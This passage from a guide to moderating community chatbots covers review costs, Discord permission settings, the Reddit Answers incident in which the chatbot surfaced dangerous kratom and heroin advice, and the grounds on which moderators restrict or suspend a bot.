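Volunteers also have to choose and configure bots. In *Adopting Third-party Bots for Managing Online Communities* (2024), Hwang, Kiene and colleagues interviewed 16 people who ran Discord servers. One expected from the instructions that setting up a bot would take an hour, but it took a week. Another lost all of a bot's settings when its developer lost the data. Some kept a backup bot, or first tested bots in a private server with a few trusted members. Several enjoyed one part of the work, deciding with others what they wanted their community to be. The interviews, held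 between January and July 2022, were mostly about bots for managing a server, whose mistakes are usually easier to see than a chatbot's.

### When checking takes longer than writing

Draft review saves a volunteer time only if checking a draft is sufficiently faster than writing an answer. Suppose that writing an answer takes h minutes, checking a draft takes r minutes, and the volunteer has to rewrite a share p of the drafts by hand. With the bot, each question takes r + ph minutes on average. Without it, each takes h. Review therefore saves time only when

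r < (1 − p)h.

If writing takes 5 minutes and 8% of drafts need rewriting, the limit is 0.92 × 5, or 4.6 minutes.

Most people can read a few paragraphs in a minute, so that seems generous, but reading alone is a poor way to catch plausible technical errors. A draft about moving worlds to a new computer might name a folder, a menu, a version number and a command. If each one takes 75 seconds to look up, checking takes 5 minutes, and the volunteer would have been quicker writing the answer. People writing from scratch tend to include only what they know and look up the one detail they have forgotten, whereas a generated draft can include details the reviewer would never have mentioned, any of which could be wrong. Asking the bot for shorter drafts is probably the easiest way to reduce r.

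The limit also depends on the question. If a volunteer can answer a common question in 30 seconds by pasting a link, checking the bot's answer has to take less than about 28 seconds to save time. Volunteers could save more time on long, difficult questions, but the answers to those are also the hardest to check.

The formula has a serious flaw, which is that it treats errors the reviewer misses as free. A reviewer who approves everything unread has an r close to zero and a p of exactly zero, and so appears to save nearly all the time. To correct for this, let m be the share of drafts that contain an error and get approved anyway, and c the minutes that each one costs other people. The condition becomes

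r < (1 − p)h − mc.

Suppose 8% of drafts are wrong and reviewers catch only a third of those, as physicians did when reviewing AI-drafted messages. Then p is about 0.027 and m about 0.053. If each missed error wastes half an hour, the limit falls from 4.6 minutes to about 3.3. Volunteers also make mistakes in their own answers, so strictly m should count only the errors beyond those they would have made themselves.

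Reviewing a bot's drafts may add to the reviewers' workload even when it saves the community time overall. The bot in the earlier examples gets 400 questions a week. Without it, 40 members might share the answering at 5 minutes a question, which is 50 minutes each and 33 hours and 20 minutes in total. With draft review, three moderators check 400 drafts at 3 minutes each and rewrite 32 of them, which takes about 22 hours and 40 minutes. This saves the community more than ten hours a week, but each moderator now spends about seven and a half hours a week on the bot. By comparison, even the busiest Reddit moderators spend 40 minutes a day, or less than five hours a week.

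The 40 members may not have wanted their time back if they liked answering questions. Before introducing draft review, an operator should therefore find out who would check the drafts and ask how many hours they are willing to give. If they offer two hours a week in total, they can check 40 drafts, so the operator should limit the bot to 40 drafts a week.

### Ways to limit a bot

A community can restrict a bot that makes too many mistakes or creates too much work for volunteers, without removing it. The table lists the restrictions roughly from mildest to strongest.

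| Restriction | Effect | Who can impose it on Discord | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | Readers learn that nobody checks the answers and where to report errors | Moderators can post a notice, and the operator can add one to each reply | The answers stay the same |
| Replies only when mentioned | The bot no longer answers people who didn't ask it | Operator | People who do ask can still get wrong answers |
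| Set channels | The bot answers only where the community wants it | Administrators | A separate bot channel may have few knowledgeable readers |
| Barred topics | People answer the risky questions | Operator | Unusual phrasings can slip through |
| Draft review | Nothing appears without approval | Operator | Reviewers need time and can miss errors |
| Suspension | The bot stops answering for a while | Administrators or the operator | Some questions may go unanswered |
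| Removal | The bot loses its access to the server | Administrators, or moderators who can kick it | Its old answers stay up |

Barring the bot from a topic is often the best choice, because some of its errors are more dangerous than others. The building-game server could send all questions about moving or restoring worlds to the help channel and let the bot answer the rest. A line in the bot's instructions may not be reliable enough for this, since models miss some requirements when they have many to follow. Having the program check each question before the model answers is safer. A check that only looks for certain words would miss "reinstalled windows, everything gone, help", so the operator should test it on real questions from the log.

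Before removing a bot, the operator should save its correction entries and test questions, which a replacement could use. Someone also has to deal with the wrong answers the bot has already posted, because members can still find them in searches.

### What Discord permissions allow

Discord calls bots and other add-ons "apps". According to Discord's *Server and Channel Management*, an app needs permission in a server to do nearly anything to that server or its channels. An administrator can therefore silence a bot even if its operator has disappeared.

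Restricting a chatbot to certain channels takes two steps, because people can reach it through ordinary messages that it reads or through slash commands, such as PETSc's /reply, which Discord passes to it directly. Discord explains that moderators used to be able to keep a bot from cluttering a channel by stopping it from reading messages there, but this doesn't stop slash commands. According to Discord's *Command Permissions*, commands work in every channel by default. To keep a chatbot out of a channel, an administrator should therefore remove its permission to view the channel and turn off its commands there. Removing the view permission has no effect on a bot with the "Administrator" permission.

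On the server's Integrations page, an administrator can choose which roles and members may use a bot's commands and in which channels, and can make exceptions for single commands. A server could let everyone ask questions but allow only trusted members to use a command that saves corrections. The bot also has its own role, and an administrator can edit that role's permissions at any time.

Permissions control where a bot can read and post, but not what it writes. According to Discord, AutoMod, its filter for unwanted words, doesn't scan messages from apps installed on the server, so moderators can't use it to block every answer that mentions the Saves folder. Only the operator can change the bot's documents or instructions, bar topics, require drafts to be reviewed, or make the bot wait for a mention. Server permissions also don't apply to private conversations with the bot, so the operator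 has to turn those off separately.

Members can also bring their own bots, because Discord lets people add an app to their account and use it in any server. These external apps don't appear on the Integrations page. An administrator can take away the "Use External Apps" permission, but the app will still reply in a message that only its user can see. After a server removes its own chatbot, some members may well turn to a private one.

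### Reddit Answers

In October 2025, moderators on Reddit faced dangerous answers from Reddit Answers, a company chatbot that they couldn't turn off. It draws on what users have posted. 404 Media's *Reddit's AI Suggests Users Try Heroin* reports that a user was reading a thread in r/FamilyMedicine on Reddit's mobile app when the app showed some "Related Answers". One, about managing pain without opioids, suggested kratom, a herbal extract that the US Food and Drug Administration warns people not to use because of risks that include liver damage and seizures.

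Slashdot's *Reddit Mod Warns 'Do Not Trust' AI-Powered 'Reddit Answers'* (2025) quotes a healthcare worker who tested Reddit Answers. The first post cited in its answer about pain urged people to stop their prescribed medication and take a high dose of kratom. The worker also asked about medical uses of heroin. One answer included a warning about addiction and links to help, but another led to a post claiming that heroin had saved the writer's life and controlled their chronic pain. Engadget's *Moderators call for AI controls after Reddit Answers suggests heroin* adds that some of the advice on fever in newborns was accurate, but some was potentially dangerous.

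Several other moderators, particularly from health communities, complained that they could neither turn the feature off nor flag a dangerous answer. The healthcare worker worried that readers would think the community had endorsed the advice, much as a user of the vLLM forum assumed that the project had approved its bot. The moderators of r/FamilyMedicine could only put an announcement at the top of the page urging members to "disregard anything it says".

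In response, a Reddit administrator told moderators that the company had changed where the answers appear and would keep adjusting this. According to Engadget, a spokesperson told 404 Media that "Related Answers" on sensitive topics would no longer appear on the pages of posts. Engadget asked which topics this covered but had not received a reply when it published. It also saw no sign that Reddit planned to let moderators decide when AI answers appear in their communities.

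The change probably removed much of the false impression that medical professionals endorsed the answers, since the answers would no longer appear beneath their discussions. But the statement is about where Reddit displays the answers, so someone who opens Reddit Answers and asks about heroin could presumably still get the same advice. The press reports describe only a handful of answers, so they can't show how often the feature gave dangerous advice. They do show that volunteers recognised and reported an error, and that the company acted within about a week. In the meantime, the volunteers, who understood the danger best, had no authority to stop it.

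Reddit has since given moderators more control over another AI tool. *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules* (Horne, 2026) describes the Rules Hub, which uses language models to judge whether a post violates the intent of a community's rules. Communities can choose whether to use it and whether it flags posts for review or removes them. Reddit had tested it in more than 700 communities by August 2026, so letting each community turn Reddit Answers on or off seems technically possible.

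Reddit may have had commercial reasons for not offering an opt-out. *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026) asked the moderators of 58 Reddit communities about hosting an experimental chatbot, and only four moderators expressed interest. That bot was for people who had posted toxic comments, so moderators had more reason to hesitate than they would with a support bot. Still, if communities had to turn on a chatbot themselves, many probably never would. A platform that wants wide use could leave the feature on by default and let moderators turn it off, which is what the health communities asked for.

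### Grounds for restricting a bot

Moderators should agree in advance on what would justify restricting the bot, so they don't have to argue about it during a crisis. They should choose grounds that volunteers can observe without knowing the bot's true error rate. The specific limits below are only suggestions.

In deciding whether to restrict the bot, the harm from a single error matters more than the bot's average accuracy. After the operator saved a correction entry, the building-game bot still gave 2.7 wrong answers a week about moving worlds. If one in ten people who received them wiped the old computer, about once a month somebody would lose everything they had built. That is enough reason to bar the bot from the topic, however good its other answers are. Communities shouldn't wait for an error about medicines, payments, account security or commands that delete data. They can bar the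 bot from these topics when they first add it.

An error that returns after a correction is also a warning sign. If it returns once, somebody may only have phrased the question differently, and the operator can repair the source document. If it returns after that repair, the operator evidently hasn't found the cause, and the bot should stop answering questions on the topic until they do. Volunteers need a dated list of corrections, because otherwise each one who sees the error may think it is new.

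The easiest way to tell whether anybody is supervising the bot is to check the age of the oldest unanswered report. If that report is two weeks old, the community isn't really correcting the bot's errors after the fact, and the bot should answer only when mentioned, or not at all, until someone takes over the reports. False reports count too, since somebody has to read them to find out they are false. An empty list proves little, because readers report so few errors.

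For draft review, moderators can time twenty checks and compare the average with the break-even limit. If the average is over the limit, it would be better to stop generating drafts for the kinds of question that take longest to check and let people answer those. Moderators will be tempted to read faster or drop the review instead, which would save time but let more errors through.

A written rule might also spare moderators some of the conflicts that make people quit, since they could stop a dangerous answer without attacking a colleague's project. The rule could let any moderator suspend the bot immediately but require evidence to lift the suspension, such as the bot answering a saved test question correctly five times in a row. A mistaken suspension usually means a day of slower answers, which is much less serious than someone losing their saved worlds. On Discord, the rule works only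 if moderators are given the necessary permissions in advance.

### When the alternative is no answer

Restricting a bot has a cost as well, because some of its answers would have helped people who then get no answer at all. Suppose that a right answer saves the person asking 10 minutes and a wrong one wastes 30. A bot that is wrong 8% of the time then saves an average of

0.92 × 10 − 0.08 × 30 = 6.8 minutes per question.

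If nobody else would have answered, the bot is worth keeping. With these numbers, it would do more good than harm as long as it was wrong less than a quarter of the time. But if members would correctly answer more than 68% of the questions themselves, and would stop once the bot was there, the community would be better off without it. A bot can therefore be useful on a quiet server at night and harmful on a busy one full of experts, even if it gives the same answers.

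This argument doesn't apply to dangerous topics. If a wrong answer destroys 40 hours (2,400 minutes) of building, an 8% error rate loses an average of 192 minutes per question, while the right answers gain about 9. Leaving those questions unanswered is better than letting the bot answer them.

However, people who get no answer may keep looking. Some will ask a general chatbot that may lack information from the community's documents, and no other member will see its mistakes. A public bot that links to its source and has a few knowledgeable people reading its answers could be safer, even if it is often wrong.

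A community can get much of the benefit by making the bot wait before it answers. The operator could set it to answer only if nobody has replied within six hours, and only on topics where a mistake would be easy to undo. Members then have the first chance to answer, and moderators have fewer bot answers to check. Some people will wait six hours for an answer the bot could have given at once, so a server with few active members might choose a shorter delay.
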